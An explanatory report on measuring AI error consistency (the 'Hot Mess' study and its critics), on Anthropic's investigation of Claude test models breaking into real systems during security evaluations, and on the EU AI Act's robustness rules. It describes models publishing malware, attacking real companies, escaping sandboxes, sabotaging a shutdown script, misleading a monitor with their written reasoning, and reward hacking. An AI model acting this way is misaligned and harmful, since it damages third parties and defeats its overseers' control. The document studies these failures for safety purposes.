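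Sohl-Dickstein (2023) argued in a blog post that an AI system could be misaligned because it narrowly pursues the wrong goal, or because it pursues no consistent goal at all, and that humans are often a "hot mess" of the second kind. *The Hot Mess of AI* (Hägele, Gema and colleagues, 2026), which Sohl-Dickstein co-wrote, turned this idea into a measurement. The research was done for a fellowship programme run by Anthropic.

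Hägele and colleagues interpret consistent failures as a sign of misalignment and inconsistent ones as something like industrial accidents. They imagine an AI system that intends to run a nuclear power plant but gets distracted by French poetry, and the plant melts down. Google DeepMind's researchers leave mistakes to ordinary safety engineering, which would be needed much more if most failures of advanced AI were like this.

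### Bias and variance

A bathroom scale that always reads two kilos too heavy has a bias. A scale that gives a different reading every time the same person steps on it has variance. Statisticians have long split error into these two parts:

error = bias² + variance

The error is the average squared distance between the model's answers and the right answer. Bias² is the squared distance between the model's average answer and the right answer, and variance is the average squared distance between its individual answers and its own average. Hägele and colleagues then define

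error-incoherence = variance ÷ error,

which is the share of a model's error that comes from varying between attempts. It runs from 0, when the model makes the same error every time, to 1, when its errors cancel out on average.

Suppose a question has four options and A is correct. The right answer is (1, 0, 0, 0), and a model that chooses B has answered (0, 1, 0, 0). It is off by 1 on A and by 1 on B, so its error is 1² + 1² = 2. If it chooses B every time, its average answer is the same as each answer, so the variance and the error-incoherence are both 0.

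A second model never chooses A either, but spreads its attempts evenly over B, C and D. Its error is still 2, because every attempt is wrong. Its average answer is (0, 1/3, 1/3, 1/3), so bias² is 1² + 3 × (1/3)² = 4/3. The remaining 2/3 is variance, which gives an error-incoherence of 1/3. The model picks among the wrong answers at random, but its error-incoherence is only 1/3 because it always avoids A.

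A third model is right 80 per cent of the time and chooses B the rest of the time. Its error is 0.2 × 2 = 0.4. Its average answer is (0.8, 0.2, 0, 0), so bias² is 0.2² + 0.2² = 0.08 and the variance is 0.32. Its error-incoherence is 0.32 / 0.4 = 0.8.

| How the model answers | Error | Bias² | Variance | Error-incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always B | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| B, C or D equally often | 2 | 1.333 | 0.667 | 0.333 |
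| Right 80% of the time, otherwise B | 0.4 | 0.080 | 0.320 | 0.800 |
| Right 80% of the time, otherwise B, C or D equally often | 0.4 | 0.053 | 0.347 | 0.867 |
| Right 99% of the time, otherwise B | 0.02 | 0.0002 | 0.0198 | 0.990 |
| Right 99% of the time, otherwise B, C or D equally often | 0.02 | 0.0001 | 0.0199 | 0.993 |

The third model shows a serious limit of the measure. Whenever it fails, it chooses B, as it would if it had a hidden reason to prefer B, yet four fifths of its error counts as variance. In general, if a model fails with probability q and always fails in the same way, its error-incoherence is 1 − q, so rarer failures look more random.

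The last two rows are nearly identical, although one model's errors all go in the same direction and the other's go in all directions. When a model is almost always right, the measure can hardly distinguish the two kinds of failure. This is a problem because the worrying agent is one that occasionally works against its users, since companies would presumably not release one that did so most of the time.

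### What the experiments found

Hägele and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family, which were current reasoning models in the summer of 2025. They used multiple-choice questions on difficult science (GPQA) and on many subjects (MMLU), tasks in which an agent repairs real software (SWE-Bench), and safety questions, such as whether the model would object to being disconnected.

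The researchers collected at least 30 attempts at each task. For the multiple-choice benchmarks, they preceded each question with ten different sets of worked examples and collected three answers per set. For SWE-Bench, they ran all 500 tasks 30 times. They also asked the leading models to give a probability for every option, so that a model could express doubt without changing its answer between attempts.

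Their most robust finding is that error-incoherence was higher when the models reasoned for longer or took more actions, on every task and with every model. This could be because harder questions take longer, so the researchers compared attempts at the same question that used more reasoning than the median with those that used less. Accuracy was about the same in both groups, but the longer attempts had much higher error-incoherence.

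By contrast, telling a model to think for longer by giving it a larger reasoning budget improved accuracy and slightly reduced error-incoherence for every model except Sonnet 4. Hägele and colleagues suspect that models with larger budgets are better at going back and correcting themselves, but couldn't check this because companies don't publish how the budgets work.

Larger Qwen3 models had lower error-incoherence than smaller ones on easy questions. On the hardest questions, error-incoherence tended to rise with model size because bias fell faster than variance. The larger models still made fewer errors overall.

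Averaging several attempts reduced variance, as the theory predicts, but not bias. The researchers collected 320 answers from o4-mini to each GPQA question and averaged them in groups of up to 32. Variance fell in inverse proportion to group size. For the third model in the table, averaging four attempts would cut the variance from 0.32 to 0.08 and the error-incoherence from 0.8 to 0.5. This is useful for exam questions, but it could not have been applied to the deletion of PocketOS's database, which took effect on the first attempt.

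High error-incoherence on SWE-Bench means that an agent's failures are mostly on tests it usually passes, and is no evidence that the failures differ from one another. This follows from the scoring, in which each repair passes or fails a number of small automatic tests. If an agent passes a test in a share p of its runs, the error is 1 − p, bias² is (1 − p)² and the variance is p(1 − p), so the error-incoherence, which is the variance divided by the error, is p. A test that the agent passes 70 per cent of the time therefore scores 0.7 whether the other 30 per cent of runs contain the same bug every time or a different one each time.

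### What the critics dispute

RobertM (2026), in the LessWrong forum post *Anthropic’s “Hot Mess” paper overstates its case*, objected first to the name of the researchers' measure, "incoherence", which in ordinary English suggests confused or self-defeating behaviour. Under their definition, a model that gives the same wrong answer to every question is perfectly coherent.

The researchers largely accepted this criticism. In the discussion under *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*, one of them proposed "cross-sample error-consistency" as a more precise name and agreed that some of the writing had overstated what the results imply for alignment, especially for superintelligence. Another apologised for parts of the blog post that accompanied the paper. The revised version of *The Hot Mess of AI* uses "error-incoherence" instead of "incoherence", which remains in the conference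 abstract.

The researchers conceded less about model size. RobertM complained that the abstract emphasised the settings in which larger models were more incoherent, although in most experiments coherence stayed the same or increased with size. With Google's Gemma3 models, for instance, error-incoherence fell with size in four of five groups of questions and rose slightly only in the hardest. One of the researchers replied that the overall trend depends on how much weight each experiment gets, and that incoherence rose robustly with size in two of three settings.

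Those two settings are a weak basis for the claim. One is Sohl-Dickstein's survey, in which five people ranked 60 animals, humans, organisations and AI models by intelligence and six others ranked them by coherence. The other is an artificial task in which the researchers trained very small models to imitate a procedure for finding the lowest point of a mathematical function. The revised blog post describes the relationship with intelligence as "inconsistent", which is a fairer summary.

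On the artificial task, the smallest models consistently missed the target because they lost the correct path and got stuck. RobertM also raised the more basic objection that this bias came from a lack of ability, not from what the models tended to pursue. Epic's first sepsis model is a real example of such bias. Poor labels can make a model repeatedly miss the same kinds of patient, which would count as bias even though the model has no aim that conflicts with its makers' purpose.

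The share of a model's error that comes from variance does not show how much error there is. RobertM imagined a model with a variance of 0.001 and a bias of 0.000001. Almost all of its error is variance, but it hardly ever errs, and RobertM saw no reason to conclude that such a model would not coherently pursue goals contrary to people's interests. One of the researchers answered that this would still be a much better position, because any unintended goal would not be consistent across copies of the model or over time. The third model in the table is a counterexample to that answer, because its failures are mostly variance but are all the same failure.

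RobertM also wrote that the paper "basically assumes away the possibility of deceptive schemers", meaning AI systems that hide a bad aim until they can act on it. The researcher replied that scheming clearly counts as bias, since a schemer consistently achieves an outcome nobody wanted. This is true of a schemer that is acting on its aim, but one that behaves well during testing adds nothing to the measured bias, and one that acts on its aim in only a few attempts will look like a model with random lapses. The researchers acknowledge in their blog post that needing well-defined right answers limits what they can measure about hidden objectives.

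Other critics doubted that variation between attempts is necessarily a fault. One commenter noted that the best strategy in many games is to randomise, so an excellent poker player would score as highly incoherent. The objection matters less for exam questions with one right answer than for negotiation or security, where being predictable can be a disadvantage.

*Another short critique of the Anthropic hot mess paper* questions the finding about length. A short chain of plausible reasoning may be able to justify only one or two of the options, while a long one could justify more. Longer attempts would then end in more varied answers because of the questions, whichever model was answering. Comparing attempts at the same question doesn't rule this out. The correlation still holds and is useful to anyone deploying an agent on long tasks, but its cause is unsettled.

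The study also had defenders, one of whom argued that a model whose general abilities outgrew its good aims would be skilled at pursuing the wrong thing and should fail consistently. Finding mostly variance is therefore some evidence against that scenario, though the commenter called it "extremely weak evidence" about much more capable AI.

### Later models

Nobody appears to have repeated the decomposition on newer models. The closest work, *An Investigation of Model Coherence* (Graham, Barsheshat et al., 2026), argues that variation in a model's answers isn't always a fault. The question may be ambiguous, so that the model reads it differently on different attempts, or the model may be indifferent between the options but have to name one.

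Their example of ambiguity is an experiment in which AI models often sabotaged a shutdown script so they could finish their work, despite instructions to allow the shutdown. This looked like self-preservation. When other researchers made clear in the prompt that the shutdown took priority over the task, the resistance largely disappeared.

Graham and colleagues therefore wrote 175 short questions that leave little room for either excuse, such as whether it is fine to drive home after four beers. They asked each model every question 20 times. Another model, Claude Opus 4.8, sorted the answers into groups that no single agent could sincerely hold together, and the researchers calculated the entropy of the groups:

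H = −Σ pₖ log pₖ,

where pₖ is the share of answers in group k. H is 0 if all 20 answers are compatible. Raising e to the power H turns it into an effective number of positions, so a model that split its answers evenly between two incompatible positions would score 2.

Sixteen models from OpenAI and Anthropic, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Fable 5, had an average H of 0.06, or about 1.06 positions per question. Each held a single position on 71 to 94 per cent of the questions. Graham and colleagues also reanalysed the raw data from *The Hot Mess of AI* and report the opposite trend on most conventional measures of consistency.

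This weakens the idea that more capable models are generally a hot mess, but it does not affect the finding about length, because the questions were short, the models had no tools, and the researchers turned extended reasoning off or kept it low. They also designed the test to catch only glaring contradictions, and they say a low score does not prove that a model is coherent.

Their most relevant result for intent concerns models that other researchers had deliberately misaligned. One team had trained GPT-4.1 to write insecure code without mentioning the flaws, which made it behave badly in many unrelated situations. This model had an H of 0.89, or about 2.4 positions per question. Asked 20 times who it was, it gave five incompatible descriptions of itself. Asked about goals its developers had not intended, it gave one answer about wanting maximum power and another about wanting to make the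 world a better place.

These answers are misaligned by most definitions and also highly inconsistent, so variance can't reliably show that a failure is only an accident. This evidence is limited because the training damaged the model, lowering its score on a standard test of school mathematics from 94 to 78 per cent. Graham and colleagues suspect that many such models are too broken to stand in for a coherently misaligned AI. But the Wolf model, trained on harmless-looking facts that fit Hitler's biography, kept its mathematical ability and was still confused about identity. It was as likely to answer "Hitler" when a user asked "Who am I?" as when the user asked who the model was.

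On professional tasks, later models seem to repeat many of their errors. *MortarBench* (Toles, Lu and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models on questions that loan officers ask about mortgage applications. It posed each question with two different sets of documents that led to the same answer, then divided a model's error rate on the second version after getting the first wrong by its error rate after getting the first right. A ratio of 1 would mean that the two errors were independent. The ratio was 10.7 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, 6.8 for GPT-5.5 and 3.0 for a small Mistral model. The researchers concluded that the overwhelming majority of errors came from false beliefs rather than chance.

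The ratios alone don't establish this, since some questions are harder than others. Suppose a model errs at random, with a 60 per cent chance of error on a fifth of the questions and a 2 per cent chance on the rest. If it gets the first version of a question wrong, that question is probably one of the hard ones, so the ratio is about 7. The researchers' reading of 36 faulty chains of reasoning by Gemini provides better support. Eight of these errors came from gaps in knowledge, such as assuming that every wire transfer is international, and a model that believes this will tend to repeat the error.

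How often a failure recurs also depends on what went wrong. *CausalDS* (2026), a benchmark for AI agents that analyse data, ran each task three times. When an agent made a data-science error in any run, it made one in all three 51.9 per cent of the time. The figure was 35.6 per cent for reasoning errors and 8.3 per cent for trouble with tools or the computing environment. A single score for the whole benchmark would hide this difference, which is useful to an engineer because running the task again is a sensible response to a tool failure but a poor one to a misunderstanding of statistics.

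### What repeated attempts reveal about intent

Splitting a model's error into bias and variance helps its builders decide how to reduce it. If most of the error is variance, averaging several attempts should help somewhat, but if most of it is bias, they need to change the model, its training or its instructions. Researchers who score agents for consistency repeat runs for similar reasons.

The consistency of a model's errors is a poor guide to whether a failure is one of mastery or of intent. A consistent error may come from a wrong aim, a false belief or a lack of ability. An inconsistent error may come from chance or from an aim that the model acts on only occasionally. Hägele and colleagues split bias into the model's departure from its training objective and the objective's departure from what people intended, and they believe the second part was negligible in their tasks. They expect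 that part to dominate as models improve if builders reward the wrong thing, so they recommend more work on reward hacking.

Comparing only the failed attempts would remove one weakness of the measure. In the table, two wrong answers always match for models that always fail towards B, but match only a third of the time for models whose errors scatter, however rare the failures are. Builders would need many more attempts to collect enough failures, though. At a failure rate of 1 per cent, 30 attempts have a 74 per cent chance of containing none.

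Even identical failures would not prove that the model has an aim, because an aim shows up across different circumstances, and repeating the same task keeps them fixed. Suppose Replit had run its agent 100 times from the moment before the deletion, and it had deleted the database in 60 of them. The company would know that the fault was likely to recur, but the result would fit an agent that tends to mistake live data for a test copy just as well as one that tends to ignore a freeze. To separate these explanations, Replit would have to change something the agent could see, such as by clearly labelling the database as live, and run it again.

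## Why did Anthropic change its verdict on the 2026 break-ins by its test models?

In late summer 2026, Anthropic reran its Claude models with altered evidence to learn why they had broken into real organisations' computer systems during security tests. It had first described the break-ins as mainly an operational failure, but six weeks later it concluded, partly because of these experiments, that the models had also been misaligned.

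### What the models did

The tests were games of capture the flag, in which a model has to break into a fictional company's system and find a hidden piece of information, the flag. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), the prompt described the test as a simulation without internet access but set no limits on where the models could look for the flag. But a misconfiguration had given the models internet access, and neither Anthropic nor Irregular, the outside company that built the tests, knew about it. The models ran without the filters that block cyberattacks in Anthropic's public products, because Anthropic wanted to measure everything the models could do.

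Anthropic found three incidents in July, when it searched 141,006 test runs, and a fourth in August while gathering transcripts for METR:

- **Claude Mythos 5** published a malicious software package in a public online library, expecting its fictional target to install it. Fifteen real systems did so before the library removed the package, less than an hour later. Anthropic believes they all belonged to security companies that install new packages to check them. One of them leaked its login details, which the model used to enter that company's database.
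- **Claude Opus 4.7** failed to find the flag, came across a real company with almost the same name as its fictional target, and attacked it. This happened in four separate runs. In the worst, the model downloaded users' records and deleted an account.
- **An internal research model** lost its target when the test software shut it down on schedule. It looked for a substitute, broke into a real company's systems, and stopped once it recognised the company.
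- **An early version of Claude Opus 4.6** accidentally made its own target unreachable and tried to abandon the task, but the command for doing so did not work. It then broke into a stranger's machine. It tried to give up seven more times during the run.

### Two verdicts in six weeks

On 30 July, Anthropic called the first three incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure". A harness is the software that runs a model in a test. The company reasoned that the models were doing their assigned task, and that the false statement about internet access had led them, "arguably reasonably", to mistake real systems for simulated ones. It saw no sign that any model was pursuing a goal of its own. It was cautiously encouraged that the newest of the three, the research model, had stopped by itself.

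Some of the evidence against this reading was already in the July post. Opus 4.7 had recognised in all four runs that the company was real, but never stopped for that reason. Mythos 5 had written that publishing its package on the real internet would be "NOT okay", then dismissed this concern, partly because the computers' clocks showed the year 2026, which it took as proof that the scene was staged.

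By 31 August, Anthropic was describing both a failure of operational security and two alignment problems. In its full assessment on 9 September, it wrote that it should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs based only on what Claude said it believed. It named two forms of misalignment: biased reasoning, which means interpreting evidence selectively in ways that justify what the model is already doing, and recklessness, which means continuing to pursue a task even when this could cause harm.

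The company used four methods to reach this conclusion, and each has weaknesses.

### Reading the models' reasoning

Claude models write out their reasoning between actions. In 72 per cent of cases, Mythos 5's reasoning described the output it had just seen as part of the simulation, and in another 27 per cent it did not address whether the output was real. Mythos 5 clearly recognised a sign of the real internet in only three cases, or about 1 per cent. Anthropic then showed the same outputs to other copies of Mythos 5, one at a time and without the rest of the session. These copies judged 79 per cent of them to be signs of a real system.

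The gap is large, but some of it could be reasonable, because the copies had not been told at the start of a session that there was no internet. Suppose a model starts out 99 per cent sure that it is in a simulation, then sees something four times as likely on the real internet as in a simulation. Its odds in favour of a simulation should fall from 99:1 to 99:4, which still leaves it 96 per cent sure. A copy that starts with no opinion would conclude from the same evidence that the system is probably real.

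This defence weakens as evidence accumulates. Four independent signs of that strength would bring the odds to 99 to 256, so the model should then think there is a 72 per cent chance that the internet is real. Mythos 5 took more than 1,800 actions and saw such signs throughout. The signs were not fully independent, since a very elaborate simulation could have produced all of them, but the model never systematically tested whether it was in one.

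The research model ran tests but misread the results. In its reasoning, it treated 31 per cent of its findings as evidence of a real system, compared with 66 per cent when a separate copy judged the same findings.

A more basic weakness of written reasoning is that models don't always write down everything that influences them. What they do write can also mislead readers. When Anthropic tested one of its automated monitors on the Mythos 5 transcript, the monitor flagged only about 1 per cent of the actions, because the model's talk of a simulation led it to classify the rest as harmless. With the reasoning removed, it flagged about half. Anthropic had made much the same mistake in July.

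### Asking follow-up questions

Investigators can also cut a transcript off, insert a question from a human, and see how the model answers. When Anthropic asked Mythos 5 whether its actions might affect real systems, the share of answers that admitted this peaked at about 88 per cent, shortly after the model decided to publish the package. The share fell to about 15 per cent within 200 actions and was near zero when the model published it. It later jumped to about 40 per cent just after the software condensed the record of the session, which added no evidence.

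Mythos 5 also admitted possible harm more often when the question promised that no operator would read the answer, in 27 per cent of cases compared with 13 per cent. When it admitted some risk, the investigators asked why it was carrying on. In 56 per cent of these cases it backtracked and insisted that everything was simulated, and in only 7 per cent did it stop or limit its actions.

Opus 4.7, by contrast, said in 89 per cent of answers that the company was real and in 75 per cent that it had authorisation to enter the company's system. It usually assumed that the organisers had an arrangement with the company. When the investigators asked who exactly had granted the authorisation, it admitted every time that it had none.

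That last result is weaker than it looks, because the model was also asked what it should do if it could not point to a specific grant, which hints at the answer. Anthropic acknowledges that rewording a question often changed the response. The answers show how a model responds to questioning and may not reflect what guided it earlier.

### Changing the evidence

Resampling does not rely on the model's own account. The investigators return to a point in the transcript, edit what the model sees, run the model again many times, and count how often it takes each action. The table shows Anthropic's main results.

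| Model | What the investigators changed | Reruns in which the model carried on |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | Nothing | About 45% |
| Mythos 5 | Added signs that the internet was real | About 45% |
| Mythos 5 | Added a plain statement that the system was live on the public internet | 0% by the original route |
| Opus 4.7 | Nothing | 69% |
| Opus 4.7 | Added a record showing that the company had existed for years | 67% |
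| Opus 4.7 | Added a notice on the company's system forbidding access | 23%, nearly all of it only reading |
| Opus 4.7 | Added an operator's note forbidding access | 0% |
| Research model | Nothing | 94.5% |
| Research model | Made the company look fictitious | 100% |
| Research model | Began its reasoning with a statement that the company was real | 0% |

The Mythos 5 results did the most to undermine the July verdict. If the model had acted only because it thought the internet was simulated, signs that it was real should have made it hesitate. With those signs, the share of reruns in which it said the target might be real rose from about 11 to 88 per cent, but its behaviour stayed the same.

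This doesn't prove that the model knew it was doing harm. In a related experiment, the investigators asked it whether its actions might affect real people or systems. Only 17 per cent of its answers acknowledged that they might after the added signs, compared with 10 per cent without them, and the margins of error overlap. The plain statement also stopped the model from publishing the package, although in 22 per cent of those reruns it looked for a simulated way to do so. It therefore seems that Mythos 5 would have stopped if the harm had been clear to it, but that it carried on without checking whether its actions could do any.

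More proof that the target was real made no difference to Opus 4.7, which already accepted that it was. However, the notice forbidding access cut the model's more intrusive actions, such as scanning the system or altering data, from 21 per cent of reruns to 2 per cent. The model was apparently willing to obey a ban on access but not to check whether there was one. It considered ownership or authorisation in its reasoning in only 1.5 per cent of reruns.

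The research model's results remove much of the reason for July's optimism. It had stopped in the real incident, but when rerun from the same point for up to ten actions, it stopped only 5.5 per cent of the time. If it had the same independent chance of stopping in every further ten actions, it would need more than 120 actions to have an even chance of stopping. If its decisions were closely linked, it might never have stopped. Even so, when new instructions let it end a broken task without penalty, it always gave up within four turns of losing its target, so it was not determined to attack.

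Another experiment suggests that the models' own activity led them to keep going. A reminder to stay within the task stopped Mythos 5 in 90 per cent of reruns when it was the last thing the model read, and in 40 per cent when the model had taken three more turns since reading it.

Edited transcripts are artificial, and in longer reruns another Claude model had to make up the outside systems' responses. Most of these experiments also began late in a session that had already gone wrong, so a model may have been continuing the pattern. Language models graded the results, and Anthropic could not check every grade by hand. Comparisons between conditions are more reliable than single percentages, because a grader that is too strict or too lenient will usually err the same way in both conditions.

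### Looking at internal activity

The fourth method is to look for differences between what a model writes and its internal activity. Anthropic used one tool that turns a pattern of this activity into a paragraph of English, and another that measures how closely the pattern resembles the activity that usually precedes a given word.

Mythos 5 explicitly referred to a simulation in 234 of its actions. For 44 of these, or 19 per cent, the first tool produced a description suggesting that the system was real. Where the model was calling its surroundings simulated, the second tool found activity associated with hedges such as "probably" and "perhaps" at 11.6 per cent of positions in the text, against 8.2 per cent in comparable passages, even though the model had not written any such hedge.

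These signals are weak. The first tool's descriptions can be false, and the second tool produces only single words. In about 4 per cent of Mythos 5's answers to follow-up questions, the first tool also described the model as rationalising, in phrases such as "building a justification for continuing". But the model was writing an argument that its surroundings were simulated, so the tool may only have been describing that text. Anthropic calls the findings inconclusive on their own.

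Anthropic's researchers trust the written reasoning and the follow-up answers most, because they have the most experience with them. Resampling seems the better basis for the new verdict, since the models' own statements had misled the company in July.

### Are the newer models better?

Anthropic also simulated the situation with a capture-the-flag task that a model could solve only by going outside its permitted scope. An automated auditor ran the scenario and tried to draw out bad behaviour. Mythos 5 did something severely harmful, such as faking an identity or planting malicious software, in 82 per cent of runs. Its successor Claude Opus 5 did so in 31 per cent, and Claude Mythos 5.1 in 33 per cent.

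This is a large improvement on Mythos 5 but not on every earlier model. In the same test Anthropic measured 21 per cent for Opus 4.6, 22 per cent for Opus 4.7 and 12 per cent for Claude Sonnet 5. Mythos 5 looks like an outlier, and its successors are back in roughly the same range as these other models. The progress is clearer on coding tasks that a model could not finish without testing the limits of its enclosure. Mythos 5 tried to get out in 59 per cent of runs, Opus 5 in 15 per cent and Mythos 5.1 in none.

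Whenever a model did serious harm in the simulated capture-the-flag task, it had said, correctly, that some part of the situation was fake. Reckless behavior is harmless if a model limits it to simulations, but not if the model can't tell simulations from reality. The rates measured in this simulation are therefore poor predictions of what the models would do on the real internet.

A separate incident at the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, partly addresses this problem. AISI had deliberately given Mythos 5 internet access, so no accidental opening could have confused it. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the model still took unsanctioned actions affecting real people and organisations in 9 of 43 runs. In the worst case, according to AISI (2026), the model submitted malicious code to a software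 project and created fake accounts to press the project's maintainer to accept the code.

XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that the two organisations disagree about why newer models did better in tests based on this case. Better training could explain the improvement, as could the models' awareness that they were being tested. If awareness explains much of it, the lower rates in Anthropic's simulation may not carry over to real use.

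### Whose failure was it?

The incidents have now acquired at least four descriptions:

| Source | Description | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 30 July | Closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure | The prompt and the models' written reasoning |
| Anthropic, 31 August | Operational security failure plus two alignment failures | A preliminary investigation |
| Anthropic, 9 September | Configuration error that exposed misaligned behaviour | All four methods |
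| OECD incident monitor | Malfunction due to misconfiguration | An AI-generated reading of press coverage |

The OECD monitor's entry, *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul*, states that it does not represent the organisation's official views. Its label, "malfunction", is the least helpful of the four because it does not separate the people's error from the models' behaviour. The open connection was not a fault in the models, and closing it would not have changed how they treat evidence.

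Other schemes also depend on what the models knew, as Google DeepMind's distinction between mistakes and misalignment does. METR (2026) separately grades how far an agent knowingly went beyond its permitted scope and what it did to avoid detection. Anthropic found no attempt at concealment in its four incidents, so they would score low for deceptiveness. The score for overreach is harder to settle because it depends on whether the models knew they were exceeding their scope. Opus 4.7 knew that its target was real but thought it had permission, while Mythos 5 kept arguing that nothing was real.

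The human failure was one of competence. Anthropic and Irregular meant to seal the tests off from the internet but failed to. They had not checked every route to the internet before starting, and nobody watched the runs closely enough to notice. The earliest incident happened in January and came to light in August. Anthropic admitted that it had relied largely on one layer of defence, the configuration of the test environment.

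The wording of the prompt made this worse. When the claim "You do not have internet access" is false, it gives the model a reason to think that anything it reaches must be simulated. Anthropic now asks its testing partners to write an instruction instead, such as "You should not access the internet", which still applies if the connection is open. It also asks them to confirm that each task is solvable, because agents often look for another way to complete a task when the intended one is blocked.

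The models' behavior can fairly be called a failure of intent if that includes accepting a serious risk of harm to finish a task. This description fits Mythos 5 best. Opus 4.7 was more careless about permission than indifferent to it, and the early Opus 4.6 kept trying to stop. Anthropic found no model with a goal beyond its assigned exercise.

The models' failure may in turn have come from another failure of mastery. Anthropic trained two versions of Mythos 5, one of them partly on tasks designed to teach it limits. Some of these tasks were impossible, and the model was rewarded only for accepting that. Anthropic worried that this training made the model lazy, and its staff found the version without it more usable. The version without it did slightly worse on alignment tests, but the difference was within the usual variation between training runs, so Anthropic released that version.

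Anthropic now considers this a mistake. When it gave a half-trained Mythos 5 more training of this kind, the model's median score for biased reasoning in simulated scenarios was 2 on a scale from 1 to 10, where 1 is best. The released model scored 4. Anthropic still has no single explanation for the behaviour. It found milder forms of biased reasoning during training, but they did not become more common as training went on, which suggests that the training was not directly rewarding them. Its earlier experiment with exploitable training tasks suggests that reward hacking also contributed, especially to escapes from the test enclosure.

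Properly sealing the tests off from the internet would have prevented all four break-ins, whatever the models' intentions. But an agent that needs the internet for its work can't be sealed off in this way, as the AISI case shows. AISI therefore treats containment and the model's behavior as separate problems. It has strengthened its test environments to prevent harm however a model behaves, and it has studied why the model behaved as it did.

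### How outsiders could check the verdict

The incident-analysis framework of Ezell and colleagues sorts such causes into system factors, contextual factors and cognitive errors, so an analyst can list them without first choosing between operational failure and misalignment. Here the system factors would include the training that Anthropic left out, the false statement in the prompt and the exit command that did not work. The contextual factors would include an open connection, a missing target and a company with a confusing name. The cognitive errors would be that Mythos 5 misunderstood the evidence and that Opus 4.7 decided to go ahead without checking whether it had permission.

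The boundaries between the categories are loose, and Ezell and colleagues advise analysts to use whichever one helps them find a remedy. The framework does not show whether Mythos 5 made an honest mistake about the evidence or a convenient one. Its main practical contribution is a list of what investigators need to test such explanations: logs of the agent's activity, documentation of the system and access to it, and information about its tools. Public incident databases usually lack this material because companies report to them voluntarily and the records can be sensitive. Anthropic has published the Mythos 5 transcript, so outsiders can examine one of the logs.

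METR has proposed a more specific set of questions, which The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* summarises. Some concern the behaviour itself:

- Which models were involved, in what conditions, and with which safeguards switched on?
- How did the agent's reasoning develop during the incident?
- Did it try to deceive people, or work with other copies of itself?
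- Would it have done something worse in different circumstances?

The rest are about causes. Investigators should ask whether particular training runs reinforced the behaviour, whether it appeared suddenly, and whether the developer's planned remedies would address the underlying cause. To answer these questions, METR wants independent researchers to be able to run the models, read complete transcripts, interview staff and search the training data. Ideally, they would also see what happens when a developer removes part of that data.

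In its September assessment, Anthropic answered most of the questions about how the models behaved and some of those about why. But the company was investigating itself, and it concluded that current training methods can probably fix these faults, which it would like to be true. In its favour, it withdrew an earlier verdict that was more flattering.

The break-in at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data, shows what an outside investigation can add. OpenAI's models had escaped a sealed test through an unknown software flaw, whereas Claude used a connection that people had left open. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that the OpenAI agents had coordinated their attack on a shared message board. Early reports said the agents were trying to steal the answers to their test. According to noze's *The METR investigation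 into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident*, METR concluded that they were mainly trying to learn how the test was scored, and that they knew this was outside their task.

METR is also investigating Anthropic's four incidents. By 9 September it had signed an agreement for an initial eight weeks, with access to further transcripts and to employees who may share confidential information. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) reported in July that Irregular was conducting its own investigation. Neither organization appears to have published findings from these investigations by early December. The October review by Jurkovic and colleagues at METR was separate, and was done under older terms that gave them much less access.

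## What do laws and standards require?

Article 15 of the EU AI Act sets the same robustness requirement for companies that build "high-risk" AI systems, whatever the companies intended. These systems include AI for hiring, education and law enforcement, and AI safety components in products such as lifts and medical devices.

### Article 15, paragraph by paragraph

Paragraph 1 requires a high-risk system to achieve "an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness, and cybersecurity" and to perform consistently in those respects throughout its life. For example, a sepsis model must still perform appropriately if a pandemic changes the mix of patients it is used on.

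Paragraph 2 is addressed to the European Commission, which has to encourage the development of benchmarks and methods of measurement.

Under paragraph 3, the provider (the company that puts the system on the market under its own name) must state in the instructions for use the system's accuracy and the metrics used to measure it. Article 13 requires the instructions to also give the levels of robustness and cybersecurity that the provider tested, and any foreseeable circumstances that could affect them. Under these rules, hospitals that bought Epic's first sepsis model would have received an accuracy figure, but it would have been based on Epic's own definition of sepsis.

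Paragraph 4, on faults and accidents, requires a system to be "as resilient as possible" to errors and inconsistencies, whether they arise inside it or in its surroundings. The 2018 draft guidelines used a similar phrase, "as robust as possible". Backup systems and fail-safe plans are possible ways to achieve this resilience. The paragraph also covers feedback loops in systems that keep learning after release. Suppose a hiring tool learns from the records of people who were hired. Employers seldom hire anyone the tool rejected, so it gets almost no evidence that a rejection was wrong, and its early errors can become permanent.

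Paragraph 5 concerns attackers and lists corrupted training data, corrupted pre-trained components, inputs designed to cause mistakes, attacks on confidentiality, and flaws in the model. The Act thus uses "robustness" for accidents and "cybersecurity" for attacks, although engineers often use "robustness" for both. In *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act*, Nolte, Rateike and Finck (2025) read both requirements as demands for resilience against disruptions to a system's performance.

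None of the five paragraphs contains a number. Article 9, on risk management, requires the provider to test the system against metrics and "probabilistic thresholds" that the provider chooses in advance to suit the system's intended purpose. It also requires the remaining risk to be "judged to be acceptable".

### Where intentions count

Article 15 of the EU AI Act does not mention the provider's intentions. Careful and careless companies have to meet the same requirement, much as they do under the EU's product liability rules. Intentions can matter later, because authorities consider whether a breach was intentional or negligent when they set a fine.

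The Act's definition of a "serious incident", which the provider of a high-risk system has to report, also depends on harm. It is an incident or malfunction that leads, directly or indirectly, to one of the following:

- a person's death or serious harm to their health
- a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- a breach of EU legal obligations that protect fundamental rights
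- serious harm to property or the environment

If a sepsis model fails to raise an alert and a patient dies as a result, the provider has to report it even if everyone involved took reasonable care. Under the third item, a hiring tool could cause a serious incident without injuring anyone, for instance by illegally discriminating against women. This definition is much easier to apply than schemes that depend on what an AI system knew, although investigators still have to establish that the system caused the harm.

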